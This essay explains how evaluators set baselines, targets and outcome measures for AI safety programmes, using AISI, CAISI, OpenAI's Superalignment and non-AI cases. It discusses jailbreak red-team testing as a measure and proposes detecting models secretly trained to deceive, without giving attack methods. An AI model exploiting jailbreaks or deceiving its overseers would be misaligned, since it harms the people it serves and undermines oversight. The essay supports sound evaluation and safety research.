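# Baselines and outcome measures for judging progress in AI safety programmes

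## What an AI safety programme tries to change, and how evaluators describe it

An AI safety programme is an organised effort, with a budget and a stated purpose, to reduce the harm that artificial intelligence does or might do. Governments, research funders and AI companies run such programmes. Much of the work concerns frontier models, meaning the most capable AI models at a given date, and a few dangers: cyber-attacks, help with chemical or biological weapons, and AI systems escaping human control. Professional evaluators of public programmes have terms for what a programme is trying to change and whether it has changed it. They developed these terms in fields such as health, schooling and foreign aid, and most also apply to AI safety.

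### Who runs these programmes, and with what powers

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI describes its mission on its website as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It has more than 100 technical staff, and it researches safeguards and tests models, often before their release. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AISI "is not a regulator". It cannot make anyone hand over a model and relies on companies' voluntary cooperation for access.

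The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests models and drafts standards. Its name changed in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and its official acronym is now CAISSI. It has no more power than AISI to compel companies. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to let it review models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. In that executive order, issued in June 2026, Trump ruled out any mandatory approval process.

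Research funders work indirectly, through the projects they support. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds high-risk research, including a programme called Safeguarded AI, whose direction it later changed. ARIA can choose which projects to fund and which to keep funding, but it has no authority over a company that doesn't take its money.

In a company safety framework, a developer says which dangerous capabilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. The developer has direct power here, because it can hold back its own model. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to the next stage of the company's latest model to strengthen its safety, as reported in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The developer can also rewrite the framework. Outside pressure so far has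 mostly consisted of further promises, such as the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026. According to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026), its signatories are to keep internal monitoring teams, commission independent assessments and set up board committees to receive the results.

### From inputs to impact

Evaluators describe a programme as a chain. Inputs are the money, staff, computing power and access to models that the programme uses. Activities are the work itself. Outputs are what the work produces directly, such as tests run or reports published. Outcomes are the changes in the world that the outputs should bring about, and impact is the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the programme. Every link rests on an assumption, and a programme can succeed at several links and then fail at the next.

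In this example, which uses invented numbers, an institute tests a new model before release. The new model will replace the developer's existing one, which is vulnerable to a certain jailbreak, an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should refuse. The jailbreak gets the existing model to help people break into other people's computers. Each month 1,000 people try this and 400 succeed. Nobody at the developer has noticed the flaw, and the new model has it too.

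The link from inputs to activities assumes that the institute has the means to test and that the developer lets it. The means can fall short. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2026 that CAISI needed $84 million a year to do everything the administration had assigned to it, and put its actual funding at about $15 million. Access can fail too, as it did for the UK's AISI in 2026, and a bigger British budget would not have fixed that. In a letter published that September, AISI wrote that Anthropic said it had given no foreign organisation access to a model called Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was over. In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that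 AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

*Our First Year*, an account of AISI by Ilott and Leung, then its director and chief technology officer, describes the usual testing methods. Automated benchmarks put hundreds of questions to a model. In red-teaming, experts on a given threat probe the model by hand. In uplift studies, which resemble randomised trials, novices or students attempt a potentially harmful task with AI, and researchers measure whether the AI helps them. In the example, suppose the testers have the access they need. They find the jailbreak, try it on a fixed list of 100 requests for help with hacking, and get working help on 40. The output is their report to the developer.

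This link depends on the tests being able to catch the flaw if it is there. That assumption is weakest for AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, gave the example of an agent booking a flight. Kapoor said evaluators used to check only whether the agent had made the right booking, so they could miss a huge mistake along the way.

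The next step depends on the developer acting on the report, which nothing obliges it to do. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the public and company assessments differ. Suppose this developer does act, and after retraining the model gives working help on only 4 of the same 100 requests. The example also tacitly assumes that the developer has repaired the flaw and not just taught the model to refuse those 100 requests.

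The developer then releases the repaired model and withdraws the old one. If the test result carries over to real use, 40 of the 1,000 monthly attempts now succeed where 400 did before, a fall of 360. But that assumes that people who fail give up. Suppose half of those 360 attempts move to another company's model and half of those succeed there. That adds back 90 successes, so the total is 130 and the fall is 270. How realistic this is depends on what other models are available. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier; through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run a private copy, which no developer can later repair. So a fix to one closed model may delay misuse by only a matter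 of months, and by less than it would have through most of 2025.

Fewer successful attempts should mean less harm if attackers need the model's help to cause it. If one success in thirty leads to damage, 270 fewer successes a month means 9 fewer damaging attacks.

The outcome is 9 fewer attacks a month, but the impact is smaller if the developer would have found the flaw anyway. If there was a two-in-three chance that its own testers would have caught the flaw before release, the institute's expected impact is a third of 9, or 3 attacks a month. Someone who saw only the test results, 40 down to 4, would have credited the institute with 12 (360 divided by 30), which is four times too many. I would not read anything into the particular figures, but the overstatement comes from omitting two ordinary corrections, neither of which is visible in the test results.

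Published accounts of real institutes mostly go no further than outputs. AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year, according to Ilott and Leung. Its pre-deployment tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Both figures count outputs, the second link of the chain.

### Goal, measure, baseline, target, proxy

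Five more terms describe how anyone would judge the example.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The state of affairs a programme aims for, in words | People cannot use the model to break into computers |
| Measure | The quantity that someone counts, with the rule for counting it | Requests, out of a fixed 100, that get working help under the jailbreak |
| Baseline | The value or course of events against which evaluators compare a later measurement | 40 out of 100, before the repair |
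| Target | The value that the measure should reach by a named date | Below 5 out of 100 by release day |
| Proxy | A quantity that evaluators measure because they cannot measure the one of interest | The score on the 100 requests, in place of the number of real attackers who succeed |

The developer met the target with a score of 4 out of 100, but did not reach the goal, because 40 people a month still get help from the model. The score also doesn't include the 90 who went elsewhere.

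DualChem is a real proxy much like the invented one. It is a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI built in partnership with CAISI. The questions are deliberately ambiguous because the same synthesis procedure might serve a good or a bad end. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it and reported, in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, that they were generally right about half the time, and the best about 67% of the time. The models also answered most of the questions they had flagged as potentially dual-use. DualChem is a proxy for how much closer a model brings a novice with bad intentions to a dangerous substance. Accuracy is relevant to that, but a model can answer correctly and add little to what the person could already find or do.

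### Three questions that people run together

How dangerous is the situation now? Has it improved? Did the programme improve it? The answers can point in different directions, and the example shows how. Let a year pass, and let ten times as many people try to misuse AI for hacking, 10,000 a month, with the same proportions as before. With the repair in place, 13% of them succeed somewhere, which makes 1,300. Without the repair 4,000 would have. Since the developer had a two-in-three chance of finding the flaw alone, the expected number in a world without the institute is

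$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1{,}300+\tfrac{1}{3}\times 4{,}000 = 2{,}200.$$

Write $S_0$ for successes a month at the start, $S_1$ for successes now, and $S_1^{*}$ for the expected number now had the institute not existed. That last quantity is the counterfactual. Then

$$\text{level}=S_1=1{,}300,\qquad \text{change}=S_1-S_0=1{,}300-400=+900,$$

$$\text{effect}=S_1-S_1^{*}=1{,}300-2{,}200=-900.$$

The problem is more than three times as bad as it was, even though the institute is preventing 900 successful attempts a month. A critic who quotes the change and a director who quotes the effect are both right, because they are describing different things. It is just as possible for the numbers to fall because attackers lose interest, and for people to credit a programme that did nothing.

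Public statements about AI safety tend to answer one of these questions while seeming to answer another. In a letter that Prime Minister Andy Burnham cited on 30 November 2026, AISI wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". It also believed, while "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outrun the ability to oversee and control them. Those statements describe the level of danger and where it may be heading. Burnham added that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyber-attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. That comparison describes change, but only roughly, because the count depends on how often investigators recognise AI's part in an attack. Neither the letter nor the comparison is evidence that AISI has succeeded or failed.

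Narayan offered a better-formed figure in October. He said a central monitoring service had helped cut the time the government takes to fix known weaknesses in its systems from 50 days to eight (the speech is reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). This figure has a baseline and is closer to an outcome than a count of tests, but it concerns cyber defence rather than the safety of AI models. Narayan's claim that the service "helped" is also a claim about its effect, whereas the 42-day reduction is the total change, and he did not estimate how much of it would have happened without the service.

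### Why AI safety is harder to judge than most policy

Evaluating AI safety programmes involves some difficulties common to all science policy and others specific to AI safety. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which housed AISI at the time, named three of the common ones in its evaluation strategy (DSIT, 2025): weak counterfactuals, benefits that take years or decades to appear, and indirect links between a programme and its results.

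The worst harms, such as AI-enabled pandemics and catastrophic losses of control over an AI system, have not happened. Evaluators therefore can't count them before and after a programme, as they can count road deaths before and after a new speed limit. Years without such a harm are consistent with a programme that works, one that does nothing, and a danger that was never large. AISI said in its letter that there was no reliable evidence that present techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Because those systems don't exist yet, evidence about them has to come from proxies and argument.

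AI models can advance faster than budgets are planned. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI for the 2027 fiscal year, but officials had prepared the request before the release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Institute for Progress regards these models as a significant jump in the ability to carry out large cyber-attacks autonomously, so the request was out of date before the fiscal year began. The think tank's own cost estimate has a similar weakness. It assumes that test suites, once built, can run for many years before they need major updates, which is hard to reconcile with its account of how fast the models are advancing.

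The last difficulty is that those who do the work often also measure it. Under the White House Accord, companies monitor their own models and commission their own outside assessors, and the Associated Press notes that they can limit these assessors' access or dispense with them. Trump's order of June 2026 also gave one government official, the director of the National Security Agency, authority both to set the classified standard for "covered frontier models" and to decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because no outsider can catch errors. CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. NIST still publishes guidance on evaluation, and on 24 November it opened a draft of *Towards Best Practices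 for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for public comment.

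## Turning a safety goal into a target that can be judged

The developer in the invented example had a target of below 5 out of 100 by release day and scored 4. An outsider would still have trouble calling that a success, because the target left open who would run the test, whether the difference between a 4 and a 6 is more than chance, and what would follow if nobody ran it. A supporter and a critic of a programme should be able to reach the same verdict from the same result. To make that possible, a target has to state the quantity, the systems or people it covers, the baseline, the date, the required value with its uncertainty, who measures it, and which results count as failure.

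### Rewriting "make frontier AI safer"

No result could contradict the goal "make frontier AI safer", because some aspect of some model will always have improved. Rewriting it starts with one harm, here biological misuse, and a quantity that bears on it. The AI Security Institute times how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. For biological misuse, that time rose 40-fold between two leading systems released six months apart. The institute still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, so hours of expert effort is a more useful quantity than whether a jailbreak exists. It needs a counting rule. Say that a jailbreak counts once it gets working answers to 40 out of 50 requests that the developer has never seen. (That rule and the other figures in this example are invented.)

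The next step is to define which models the target covers. Suppose it covers every model that five named companies offer to the public, in the version that ordinary users get. Each model should have to pass separately, since an average would hide a weak model that users could switch to when another refused their requests. The target excludes open-weight models, whose safeguards any user can remove. Its wording should make this exclusion explicit, or readers will assume that those models are included.

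Whether a target is met can depend heavily on which cases it covers. The UK's science department, DSIT, aims to answer 80% of letters and emails from the public within 20 working days. In its annual report for 2025–26, DSIT (2026) reported a result of 89%, up from 62% the year before, but it fell short of 80% in eleven of the twelve months. In February 2026 it received 9,164 enquiries, three-quarters of the year's total, largely because of letter-writing campaigns, and it answered 98% of them on time. Without February, the figure is 61%, about the same as the year before. DSIT acknowledged that the campaign letters had raised the overall result. If the target had covered campaign letters separately, the same year's work would have been judged differently.

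Suppose that in January 2027 the weakest of the covered models withstands testing for 10 hours on average. This is the baseline. The later measurement has to use the same rule and equally skilled testers, or a change in the testers could look like a change in the models. The target is 40 hours by 31 December 2027. An interim target of 20 hours at the end of June would give the programme time to react to a shortfall.

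Now the uncertainty. Eight experts attack a model separately in December and need 480 hours between them, an average of 60. That looks comfortably above 40. But eight people are a small sample, and they may have been unlucky. If an expert's chance of success is the same in every hour, the lowest true average that fits the result at 95% confidence is

$$\frac{2T}{\chi^2_{0.95,\,2n}}=\frac{2\times 480}{26.3}\approx 36.5\ \text{hours},$$

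where $T$ is the total number of hours, $n$ is the number of experts, and the denominator comes from a standard statistical table (the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with $2n$ degrees of freedom). So the test has not established 40 hours. Twenty experts with the same average of 60 would give a lower bound of 43 and a pass, at the cost of 1,200 hours of skilled work per model instead of 480. The constant chance is a rough assumption, since real attackers learn as they go.

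Someone other than the developer should choose the testers. The definition of failure needs the most care, because inconclusive cases count as failures. A model whose lower bound is under 40 hours fails, even if its average is higher, because the programme is claiming an improvement and has to show it. A model that a company withholds from the testers also fails, since the company could otherwise improve the overall result by withholding its weakest model.

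The target now reads:

> By 31 December 2027, an expert will need at least 40 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in each model that the five named companies offer to the public. The baseline is 10 hours, the average for the weakest model in January 2027. Independent testers will measure the time. A model fails if the 95% lower bound is under 40 hours or if its developer refuses access.

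This target is much longer than "make frontier AI safer" and covers much less, but it is possible to tell whether a programme has missed it. The target leaves out cyber-attacks and loss of control, and jailbreak hours are only a proxy for biological misuse.

### OpenAI's Superalignment goal

*Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) committed OpenAI to solving, within four years, the core technical challenges of getting AI systems that are much smarter than humans to follow human intent. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead a new team working on the problem. OpenAI also dedicated 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the effort.

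The goal had a date, July 2027, and a budget. It also had an outside judge of sorts, because OpenAI wrote in a footnote that solving the problem includes producing evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. Few safety goals go that far, though OpenAI did not say how anyone would establish that the community was convinced. The goal also included nothing to check before 2027. OpenAI mentioned "increasingly useful metrics for progress" but named none.

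The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and folded its work into broader research, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Goldman (2024). A few days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never got the promised computing power, according to people familiar with its work. Quartz's summary of Kahn's reporting added that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. One source said the company had never settled whether the pledge meant 20% or 5% a year for four years.

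Those two readings differ by a factor of four. The words "secured to date" also tie the pledge to the computing power that OpenAI had in July 2023. If its total had doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 stock would have been only 2.5% of the total three years later. The evidence that OpenAI broke its pledge comes from unnamed sources, and the company did not immediately answer Quartz's request for comment. If OpenAI had defined the quantity and published a figure each year, people could have checked the pledge without relying on unnamed sources.

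There is even less evidence about the research itself. In May 2024, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the team was ahead of schedule or far behind, and the deadline has still not passed. OpenAI's plan could have supplied an interim measure, because the team meant to train misaligned models deliberately and confirm that its techniques detected the worst kinds of misalignment. A milestone for July 2024 might have been to detect nine out of ten models that a separate group had secretly trained to misbehave, with at most one false alarm among ten ordinary models. If the team had missed it, OpenAI would have had evidence of a problem with three years left. Other developers, including Anthropic, have since published dated goals, but a date alone doesn't establish what would count as meeting the goal.

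### What the British government counts

AISI's early progress reports counted mostly people. In the *third progress report*, Hogarth (2024), the institute's chair, called the team's cumulative years of experience in frontier AI its "core KPI" (key performance indicator). The total had risen from 150 in November to 168 in January. Hogarth also reported 23 technical researchers, with an aim of 50 to 60 by the end of the year, and more than 20 partner organisations, twice as many as in the previous report. By May the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to its *Fourth progress report* (AI Safety Institute, 2024). The department had employed one AI researcher when Hogarth arrived in June 2023.

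This was reasonable for a body a few months old, which needed testers before it could test anything. The staffing aim also had a number and a date, so it was possible to tell whether the institute had met it. The KPI was weaker. If time at the institute counts as experience, 23 people add nearly four years in two months just by staying, which is about a fifth of the increase Hogarth reported. He didn't say how much experience would be enough, or what the government would do if the team had too little.

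By 2026 DSIT was counting AISI's outputs as well as its staff. In its latest annual report, DSIT credits AISI with testing more than 30 of the most advanced models, securing access agreements with the major developers, publishing its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and expanding its technical staff. These are inputs and outputs, and the performance report does not include the number of vulnerabilities found, the number of fixes developers made, or an estimate of AISI's effect on misuse.

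DSIT places AISI's work under an outcome called "technology you can trust", which has a single indicator: the percentage of adults who say they encountered potentially harmful content or behaviour online in the past four weeks. It was 63% in spring 2022 and 66% in summer 2025. The survey covers about 50 types of harm, and DSIT attributes part of the rise to the addition of new categories. AISI could do its job very well or not at all without changing this percentage. None of the department's ten principal risks at the end of the financial year concerns the misuse of frontier models or the loss of control over them. DSIT also replaced its priority outcomes in December 2025, eight months into that year, and never published the plan that contained the old ones. It says it is updating its indicators to match the new outcomes, so AISI may get a better one.

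AISI and ministers do mention vulnerabilities elsewhere. AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that its biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of them, and that a separate exercise on AI agents had identified 62,000. The two counts are very unlikely to use the same unit. Beaumont headed the item "uncovered and helped fix" but didn't say how many were fixed. The UK government (2025) likewise announced that AISI was helping companies to find and fix flaws before wide use. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in March 2026, Narayan (2026) said that developers had addressed "a large number" of the vulnerabilities before release. This claim about an outcome could easily be true, but nobody can compare "a large number" with next year's figure.

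A published count of vulnerabilities would also be weak evidence of progress. The count rises both when testers get better and when models get worse, so a programme can't say in advance whether it wants the number to go up or down. A better measure would be the share of serious flaws reported to developers that AISI's testers can no longer exploit three months after the report. AISI could measure this by re-running its own attacks, as long as developers continued to give it access.

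The same annual report contains a target for gigabit broadband that can be judged, so the department knows how to write one. Both of the AI safety efforts compare poorly with that target.

| Part | OpenAI's Superalignment | AISI, in DSIT's annual report | Gigabit broadband, in the same report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | None for the research; a share of computing power for the budget | Models tested, technical staff | Share of premises that can get at least 1 gigabit per second |
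| Coverage | AI much smarter than humans | "Most advanced" models | UK homes and businesses |
| Baseline | None | None | 47% in September 2021 |
| Date | July 2027 | None | End of 2025 |
| Required value | "Solved" | None | 85% |
| Who measures | The research community, by no stated method | AISI and DSIT | Ofcom, the communications regulator |
| Failure | Not stated | Not stated | Below 85% |

Ofcom's figure for gigabit broadband coverage in July 2025 was 86%. Progress in broadband is much easier to measure than progress in AI safety, because engineers agree on what a gigabit is and can check whether a cable reaches a house. AISI therefore has a reasonable excuse for not having a comparable required value, but it should still have a baseline.

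### What public rules ask for

The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993, which Congress overhauled in the GPRA Modernization Act of 2010, normally requires American federal agencies to state their performance goals in an objective, quantifiable and measurable form. Agencies must name the officials responsible, explain how they will check their data, and report each year on whether they met the goals and, if not, why. The largest agencies also choose a few priority goals to reach within two years, with quarterly milestones that their leaders review. If an agency misses a goal three years in a row, the White House budget office must propose remedies to Congress. These rules cover most of what makes a target possible to judge, including what happens after failure. They apply to CAISI only through its parent, the Commerce Department, and do not apply to AI companies.

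The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has advised them since the 1990s on "managing for results". Its basic advice is to define the desired outcomes, measure performance against them, and use the measurements when making decisions. In a 2002 review of the American tax service, GAO listed nine attributes of a good set of measures, including numerical targets, reliability and balance. A balanced set does not push staff towards one priority at the expense of the others.

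The UK relies on two Treasury guides. The Green Book, on appraising proposals, calls for objectives that are specific, measurable, achievable, realistic and time-limited. The Magenta Book, on evaluation, advises planning an evaluation while the programme is still being designed. It distinguishes how well staff carried out the programme from what difference it made and whether that was worth the money. DSIT committed to following both books in its evaluation strategy. It expects to spend about 1 to 10% of a programme's budget on evaluation, and it requires a steering group of outside challengers for programmes above £40 million that need its investment committee's approval. DSIT's budget for the four years to 2030 includes £240 million for AISI. At the strategy's rates, DSIT would spend between £2.4 million and £24 million on evaluating what the institute achieves, and even the lower sum would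 pay for re-running many old attacks.

Compliance with rules like these can itself be measured. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) audited how far 23 civilian agencies had met federal requirements on AI. Ten had met all the requirements that applied to them, twelve had met some, and one was exempt. Such a count is easy to produce, allows comparison between agencies, and leaves little room for argument, because an agency either has the required document or lacks it. It also shows Congress which agencies to press on compliance. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies.

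However, the requirements were tasks such as preparing an inventory of AI uses and planning how to update it. An agency could list a dangerous system in its inventory, keep running it, and still meet every requirement. The inventory could be incomplete or wrong, too. GAO found that only five of the 20 agencies that reported AI uses had provided comprehensive information, and two inventories contained uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. Compliance can also lapse after an auditor has recorded it. GAO had recommended that the White House budget office publish a roadmap for its AI policy guidance. In July 2024, GAO marked the recommendation as implemented because an executive order of October 2023 contained a list of actions and deadlines, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

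### Improving, and being safe enough

All the targets so far ask whether things got better. Regulators of older dangers also ask whether the risk is tolerable, which is a separate question. Write $R_0$ for the risk at the start, $R_1$ for the risk now, $r$ for the promised reduction, and $L$ for the most that the public should have to bear. Then

$$\text{improvement target: } R_1\le(1-r)R_0,\qquad \text{limit: } R_1\le L.$$

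If a risk starts at ten times the limit, a programme that halves it meets a 50% improvement target but leaves the risk at five times the limit. A risk can also double from a tenth of the limit to a fifth and remain tolerable.

Aviation uses both ideas. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, requires each state to establish an "acceptable level of safety performance", expressed as indicators, such as the rate of a certain type of incident, and targets for them. The 2013 edition of ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* illustrated how to add alert levels. Suppose that last year's monthly incident rate averaged 0.20 per 1,000 flights, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A 5% improvement target would then be an average of 0.19 this year. The alert levels are one, two and three standard deviations above last year's average, at 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35. One month above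 0.35, two months in a row above 0.30 or three in a row above 0.25 triggers an alert, which the state has to investigate even if it meets its target for the year.

These alert lines depend on last year's record, so a state with a poor record gets lenient ones. Other limits don't depend on past performance. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), suggested that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 is generally intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose the risk. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Whoever creates a risk between these levels must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable.

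The 40 hours in the jailbreak example is an improvement target. It is four times the baseline, but nothing in the example shows that 40 hours is enough. To turn it into a limit, someone would have to estimate how long a determined group would keep trying and how much a success would help them, then decide how much of the resulting risk the public should accept. That last step is a political decision, which the state makes in aviation. AI companies come closest to setting limits when they name capabilities that oblige them to add safeguards or hold a model back, but they choose these thresholds themselves and define them mostly in words rather than numbers.

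### Should a young field have numerical targets?

One objection is false precision. The 40-fold rise in jailbreak time compares only two models on one type of misuse. A minister could cite it in a speech as proof that AI is 40 times safer, and an opponent could reply that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Figures are easily misused this way because they are easy to repeat without their caveats. People in established fields know from long experience how far to trust an indicator, but nobody has that experience with jailbreak hours.

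Another objection is that staff and money go to whatever a target counts, and in a young field the people who set it are likely to leave out something important. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it expected its alignment priorities to "evolve substantially". In May 2024 the AI Safety Institute expected that AI agents might soon change the kind of risk that models posed, and said it was uncertain what capabilities might exist by the end of 2025. If either organisation had fixed a three-year target at that point, for instance on how much dangerous knowledge a chatbot gives away, it would have kept its researchers working on an outdated problem. Targets are also subject to Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim at it.

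Both objections are sound, but they assume that people without a number will use careful judgement instead. AISI's early reports suggest otherwise. Lacking a measure of safety, the institute counted researchers, and a headcount is no less precise and neglects far more. Using the lower bound partly remedies false precision. The estimate of 60 hours looked impressive, but the lower bound left even 40 unproven. Neglect is harder to fix, but a programme can publish a list of what its target leaves out and limit the damage from a bad choice of quantity by setting a deadline of one year instead of three.

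American law also allows the budget office to accept a goal described in words if an agency can't quantify it. The agency must describe both a minimally effective programme and a successful one, precisely enough for an independent person to determine which description the programme has met. Superalignment could have used such descriptions. A minimally effective team would be able to detect most of the models that outsiders had secretly trained to deceive it. A successful team would have a method that a panel of outside researchers, named in 2023 and given full access to the models, had failed to defeat after six months of trying.

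## Baselines: what progress is compared with

The jailbreak target in the last section used a past value as its baseline, 10 hours of expert effort in January 2027. Most claims of progress do the same, often because no other baseline is available. Evaluators can also compare a result with the counterfactual (what would have happened without the programme), with a similar group outside the programme, or with a fixed standard. The same result can look like a success against one of these baselines and a failure against another.

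### One result, four baselines

In a hypothetical example, a developer runs two chatbots, A and B, on the same model. In January each has 40 successful misuses per million sessions. The developer then adds a safeguard to A and leaves B unchanged. A year later A has 30 and B has 50.

A has improved by 25% compared with its past level. This baseline shows whether the rate has changed, and it takes only two measurements. It is misleading when something besides the safeguard has also changed. Something else evidently did change here, because misuse of B rose by 25% with no change to its safeguards. The starting date matters too, since a developer who starts counting in an unusually bad month can expect a fall whatever it does.

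The baseline for judging whether the safeguard made a difference is the counterfactual, here A's rate without the safeguard. Nobody can observe that rate, so it has to be estimated. If A's rate was 32 two years before the safeguard, 36 a year before and 40 at the start, extending the line gives 44, and the actual rate of 30 is 32% lower. But a developer who forecasts 80 instead can claim to have prevented more than 60% of misuse, and no later observation can prove the forecast wrong.

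B is a comparison group, a similar product without the safeguard, measured over the same year. Its 50 is probably a better estimate than a straight line of what A's figure would have been without the safeguard, because whatever helped attackers that year is likely to have affected both chatbots. Compared with B's 50, A's 30 is a 40% reduction. This baseline is misleading if A and B were not alike to begin with, or if the safeguard on A changed what happened on B.

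Finally, suppose the developer has promised no more than 10 misuses per million sessions, a fixed standard of the kind described in the last section. A's rate is three times that limit. Meeting the standard would not prove that the safeguard worked, since a chatbot that nobody attacked would meet it without any safeguards.

| Baseline | Question | Value | A's rate of 30 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past level | Has the rate changed? | 40 | 25% lower |
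| Counterfactual, from the earlier trend | Did the safeguard make a difference? | 44 | 32% lower |
| Comparison group | How did A do against a similar product? | 50 | 40% lower |
| Fixed standard | Is the rate acceptable? | 10 | three times too high |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, so a developer who chooses the baseline after seeing the results can usually find one that makes progress look good. Naming the baseline in advance prevents this and takes no extra work.

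### Difference-in-differences

The usual way to use a comparison group is to subtract its change from the change in the treated group. Write $T_0$ and $T_1$ for the treated group's rate before and after, and $C_0$ and $C_1$ for the comparison group's. Then

$$\text{effect}=(T_1-T_0)-(C_1-C_0)=(30-40)-(50-40)=-20.$$

Since both chatbots started at 40, comparing 30 with 50 would have given the same answer. Difference-in-differences is more useful when the groups start at different levels. If B had gone from 80 to 100, a simple comparison would suggest that the safeguard prevented 70 misuses per million. Difference-in-differences subtracts the starting gap of 40 and gives an effect of 30.

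It depends on an assumption called parallel trends: without the safeguard, A's rate would have changed by the same amount as B's. Evaluators can't test this directly, because they never see A without the safeguard in the second year. They can check whether the two rates moved together in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more believable, but not proven. Evaluators must also choose whether to measure the change in absolute or percentage terms, since B's rise from 80 to 100 misuses per million is a rise of 20 per million, or 25%. If A would have risen by 20, the counterfactual is 60 and the effect is 30, whereas a 25% rise gives a counterfactual of 50 and an effect of 20.

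Displacement is a particular problem in AI because people can switch products in seconds. The original data could also arise if both chatbots had the same number of sessions and would each have reached 45 misuses per million without the safeguard. Suppose the safeguard stops 15 misuses per million on A, but 5 of them happen on B instead. A again ends at 30 and B at 50, so the formula again gives a reduction of 20. The true reduction is 15 on A and 10 across the two chatbots.

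### Treating the worst performers

Regulators and developers naturally want to deal with the worst cases first. This can create an improvement out of nothing.

Suppose 100 companies build chatbots on the same model. Each has 250,000 sessions a month and the same underlying rate of 40 misuses per million sessions, or an average of 10 misuses a month. The monthly counts vary by chance, and the ten companies with the highest counts will average about 16 misuses, or 64 per million. The developer gives these ten a safeguard that has no effect. The next month, their rate returns to about 40 per million because their high counts were due to chance. Comparing the two months would make it look as if the safeguard had cut misuse by more than a third.

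Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Using the other 90 companies as a comparison group would make the error slightly worse. Their rate was slightly low by chance in the first month, at about 37 per million, so it rises to 40 while the treated companies' rate falls.

Real companies do differ, so a bad month is usually part bad luck and part bad safeguards. If $m$ is the average rate across companies, $x$ is one company's rate this month, and $r$ is the correlation between companies' rates in successive months, the best simple forecast for that company's next month is

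$$m+r(x-m).$$

In the example $r$ is zero, because the companies differ only by luck. With $r=0.5$, a company at 64 should expect 52 next month without any intervention, and only a fall below 52 would suggest that a safeguard had helped. One remedy is to choose the companies on one month's figures and take the baseline from another month, before treatment begins. A better one is to pick the worst 20 and randomly choose ten of them to get the safeguard, since both halves will then regress equally. An institute that re-tests only the models with the worst safety scores faces the same problem if its tests are noisy.

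### The Partnership for Patients

The American government launched the Partnership for Patients in April 2011 to cut preventable harms that patients acquire in hospital, such as infections, falls and bad reactions to drugs, by 40%, and readmissions within 30 days by 20%. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main federal health insurance schemes, paid 26 networks to recruit hospitals and spread good practice among them. More than 3,700 hospitals joined.

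In February 2013 CMS announced that early elective deliveries had fallen by 48% among 681 of these hospitals and that the national readmission rate had fallen from 19% to 17.8%. AHRQ, the federal agency for research on healthcare quality, later estimated that harms had fallen from 145 per 1,000 discharges in 2010 to 121 in 2013. It estimated that this meant 1.3 million fewer harms, about 50,000 fewer deaths and $12 billion saved. AHRQ described the Partnership as a catalyst, but also wrote that the reasons for the progress were "not fully understood".

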